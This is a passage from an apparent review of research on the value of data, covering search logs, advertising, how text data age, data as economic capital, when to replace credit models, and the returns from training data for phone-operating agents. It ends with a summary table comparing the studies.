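The study found no sign that search results got worse. On average, each search site in the sample received 0.85% of the clicks leaving a search engine. In the comparison using two months of data, Bing's change lowered this share by an estimated 0.05 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 0.13 points to a rise of 0.03, which rules out a large immediate effect. With six months of data, the interval runs from a fall of 0.32 points to a rise of 0.23, so the data don't rule out a slower decline in quality.

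The policies were mainly about anonymity, which is a more basic problem with treating the study as a test of the amount of data. Bing, for example, removed the IP address attached to each search after six months. If it kept the queries and clicks, it could still learn which results people preferred. The study is therefore better evidence about the value of linking old searches to individual users than about the value of old searches.

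Chiou and Tucker suggest that old search logs may help little because many searches concern recent events. Many others are new. Google reported in 2008 that a fifth of each day's searches had not appeared in the previous 90 days.

### Advertising and recommendation

Findings on advertising and recommendation also differ about when returns run out. *Time and the Value of Data* (Valavi, Hestness and colleagues, 2020) cites Arnold and others, who argue that a larger volume of data does not improve the quality of advertising services. By contrast, Bajari and colleagues cite a 2013 study by de Fortuny and others that tested a simple classifier on data from online content providers and a bank. The classifier's predictions kept improving even when a dataset had more than 500 million entries, though with some signs of diminishing returns.

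Records of online behaviour may keep their value for the same reason that data on rare queries do. Most people visit only a few of the pages they could, so even a huge dataset contains little about most combinations of person and page. In Schaefer's test on film ratings, errors fell faster as the dataset grew, which is consistent with this explanation.

### How text loses value with age

Valavi and colleagues measured how quickly text becomes outdated. They divided Reddit posts by date, trained a separate version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on each period, and tested how well each version predicted the next word in current text. They valued each old dataset by its *equivalent size*, the amount of current text that would train an equally accurate model. After about seven years, 100 MB of text had an equivalent size of only 50 MB.

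Valavi and colleagues prove that the rate at which data loses value depends on the size of the dataset, and that larger datasets lose a greater share of their value. So we can't assume that all text loses half its value every seven years, or about 9% a year. Under their assumptions, even an unlimited amount of old data is worth only a limited amount of current data.

The scaling law shows how this can happen. Suppose excess loss falls with the exponent of 0.32 that Frank measured, and that seven years of language change add a fixed amount to the loss. The table uses the amount that makes 100 MB of seven-year-old text worth 50 MB of current text. The other figures in the table are illustrative, not measured.

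| Old text | Worth in current text | Share of value kept |
|---|---|---|
| 100 MB | 50 MB | 50% |
| 1,000 MB | about 270 MB | 27% |
| 10,000 MB | about 1,000 MB | 10% |
| Unlimited | about 7,800 MB | close to 0% |

When a dataset is small, most of a model's error comes from having too little data, and outdated language adds comparatively little. A large dataset removes most of that error, but none of the error from outdated language. In this example, a new company with 8,000 MB of current text would have a better model than a rival with any amount of seven-year-old text.

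Adding old data to new data can also make a model less accurate, because some word associations that held seven years ago are spurious in current text. Valavi and colleagues therefore advise a growing company to discard its least relevant old data and rely more on new data. A small company has more reason to keep old data, because it has little other data.

They argue that this explains why studies of search and advertising find little benefit from large stores of data, since both rely on information that goes out of date quickly. That is plausible, but their experiment covers one task and one website. Text about grammar or geometry presumably ages more slowly than posts about current events.

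### Data as capital

*The Missing Value of Data* (Bhutani, Ordoñez and Veldkamp, 2026) estimates what ageing data are worth to the whole economy. National accounts count a delivery van as an investment that loses value over time, but they mostly leave out the records a company collects from its own sales. They also leave out the discounts or free services customers receive in return for their data.

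Nobody can directly observe how much useful data a company has, so Bhutani and colleagues infer it from how accurately companies forecast their own revenue. They assume that a company with better data about its customers, costs and stocks will forecast revenue better. They then use the relationship between forecast errors and profits to put a price on the data. Their model allows for the reverse effect, in which profitable companies make more sales and so collect more data.

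They estimate that the missing value is about 1.5% of GDP and has been fairly stable for two decades. They attribute this to diminishing returns and to the faster depreciation of large stocks of data, as in Farboodi and Veldkamp's model. Veldkamp co-wrote both papers.

This study goes further than most by connecting data to profit. But its model of data partly builds in diminishing returns, so its estimate is not independent evidence of them. A company may also forecast its revenue accurately because its business is stable, not because it has good data. Bhutani and colleagues checked for this and found that forecasts improved when companies employed more people to work with data. More accurate forecasts had a significant effect on profits, but employing these workers did not by itself.

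### When old records lack a new feature

Old data can also lose their usefulness when a company starts recording something new. Suppose a bank has scored loan applicants for years and can now see their current-account transactions. The old records don't include transactions, so a model that uses transactions starts with very few examples. *The Challenger* (Digalakis, Pérignon and colleagues, 2025) studies when a company should replace its existing model with a new one of this kind.

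They assume that the new model's shortfall from its best possible performance shrinks as a power of the amount of data, with exponent α. If the bank will use the model for a total of T months, it loses a month of benefits by waiting one more month, but gets a slightly better model for the rest of the period. After t months of collecting data, the improvement from one more month is proportional to t^(−(1+α)), and the bank benefits from it for nearly T months. The best waiting time, at which the loss equals the gain, is therefore proportional to T^(1/(1+α)).

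With α = 0.5, for example, a bank whose horizon is eight times as long should wait four times as long. The costs of data and retraining determine whether switching is profitable at all. A new model that improves slowly may not be worth the wait, even if it would eventually be better.

Digalakis and colleagues tested several rules on real credit-scoring data. One extrapolated the recent trend in performance and came close to the best possible result. Another judged the new model only on its latest performance and sometimes rejected it too early because the first estimates were noisy.

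### Agents that use a phone

The systems so far predict something or rank results for a person, but an agent also has to act. *Beyond Next-Screen Prediction* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that operate Android phones by tapping, typing and scrolling. At each step, one model suggests up to three actions and a second, the ranker, chooses among them. Tang and colleagues trained the ranker on recorded tasks and checked whether it chose the recorded action.

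| Training examples | Ranker's accuracy when a suggestion matched the recording | Errors removed since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 84.9% | |
| 5,000 | 89.0% | 27% |
| 10,000 | 90.1% | 10% |
| 26,365 | 91.1% | 10% |

The first 3,000 extra examples raised accuracy by 4.1 points, and the last 16,365 raised it by 1.0. Returns also diminished in proportional terms, because multiplying the data by 2.6 in the final increase removed no larger a share of the errors than the previous doubling. One possible reason is that several actions can be correct, but the test accepts only those that match the recording. Tang and colleagues trained each ranker for two passes through its data, so rankers with more data also received more training.

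These accuracies exclude steps where no suggestion matched the recording. In the main test, with up to three suggestions per step, a match was available at 56.1% of steps. The ranker chose correctly at 50.1% of all steps, compared with 43.8% for always taking the first suggestion. More training examples for the ranker could therefore add at most 6 points. Generating a second batch of suggestions raised the ranker's accuracy to 52.5% without extra training data.

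Tang and colleagues also used the recorded examples to train a model that suggests actions. Its first suggestion matched the recording 61.4% of the time without this training, 48.0% after training on 2,000 examples, and 65.4% after training on 26,365. A developer who stopped at 2,000 examples might have concluded that the data were useless. The larger training set also reduced the average number of different actions suggested per step from 2.7 to 1.3, which left the ranker fewer to choose from.

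### Predictions that do not change the action

Many agents try to choose better actions by predicting what the screen will look like after each one. Tang and colleagues tested whether these predictions help. They trained two rankers on the same examples, one with the predicted screens and one without, and defined the predictions' "decision value" as how much better the first ranker chose actions than the second.

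Adding predictions of the next screen barely changed the ranker's AUC, by −0.0003 with one set of suggestions and +0.0005 with another. Training a ranker had raised the AUC by 0.17 to 0.18 compared with using the suggesting model's own confidence. The current screen and the proposed action apparently contained nearly all the information the ranker could use, in which case more accurate predictions of the next screen would help it little.

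The ranker also helped agents finish whole tasks. On 116 tasks in AndroidWorld, a test in which agents operate real apps, it raised the success rate by 5.8 to 16.4 percentage points, depending on which model suggested the actions. Tang and colleagues trained the ranker for this test only once, so the experiment doesn't show how success depends on the amount of data.

The way an agent uses predictions can also make them less reliable. *StartLux-Decision* (Zhuang, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes models that assign probabilities to a fixed list of options, such as whether or not a request complies with a policy. Answers that one of these models rated 80% to 90% likely to be correct were correct 92% of the time, but only 78% of the time when the model had picked them as the highest-scoring of 32 answers.

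Choosing the answer with the highest score favours those the model scores too high, and a longer list is more likely to contain one. A developer who measured accuracy on single answers would therefore overestimate how well the system works in use. Zhuang and colleagues reduced the problem by adjusting the probabilities to account for how the system selects its answers.

Their results also include a large gain from reasoning rather than from added examples. On a test they designed, the largest model answered 39% of questions immediately and reasoned in writing about the rest. Reasoning raised its accuracy on those harder questions from 57% to 93%. This 36-point gain required training the model to reason, but it was far larger than the 6 points the phone agent's ranker gained from 13 times as much data.

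### The results compared

The last column shows what researchers measured. "Prediction" means they measured only the accuracy of a forecast or result, "action" means they measured what a user or agent did, and "outcome" means they measured or simulated the eventual benefit.

| System | Range of data | Measure | Shape of returns | How far it was measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon forecasts, longer histories | Up to 278 weeks per product | Big forecast errors | Positive; levels off after about three years if adjusted for date | Prediction only |
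| Amazon forecasts, more products | Up to about 15,700 per category | Big forecast errors | Mostly flat, sometimes negative | Prediction only |
| Bing, new queries | 1 to about 10,000 searches per query | Click-through rate | About the same gain per doubling | Action |
| Bing with Google's data | Bing's own data or both companies' | Market share and benefit to users | Close to zero | Outcome, simulated |
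| Small search engine | Less or more data on rare queries | Quality of results | Positive | Prediction only |
| Bing and Yahoo logs | 18 months cut to 6, and 13 cut to 3 | Repeat searches | No detectable change | Action |
| Language model trained on Reddit | Text up to about seven years old | Next-word prediction | 100 MB falls in value to 50 MB | Prediction only |
| Companies' own data | Inferred from revenue forecasts | Forecast errors and profits | Diminishing, partly by assumption | Outcome, estimated |
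| Phone agent, choosing actions | 2,000 to 26,365 examples | Match with recorded action | Diminishing | Action, on recordings |
| Phone agent, suggesting actions | 0, 2,000 and 26,365 examples | Match with recorded action | Negative at first, then positive | Action, on recordings |
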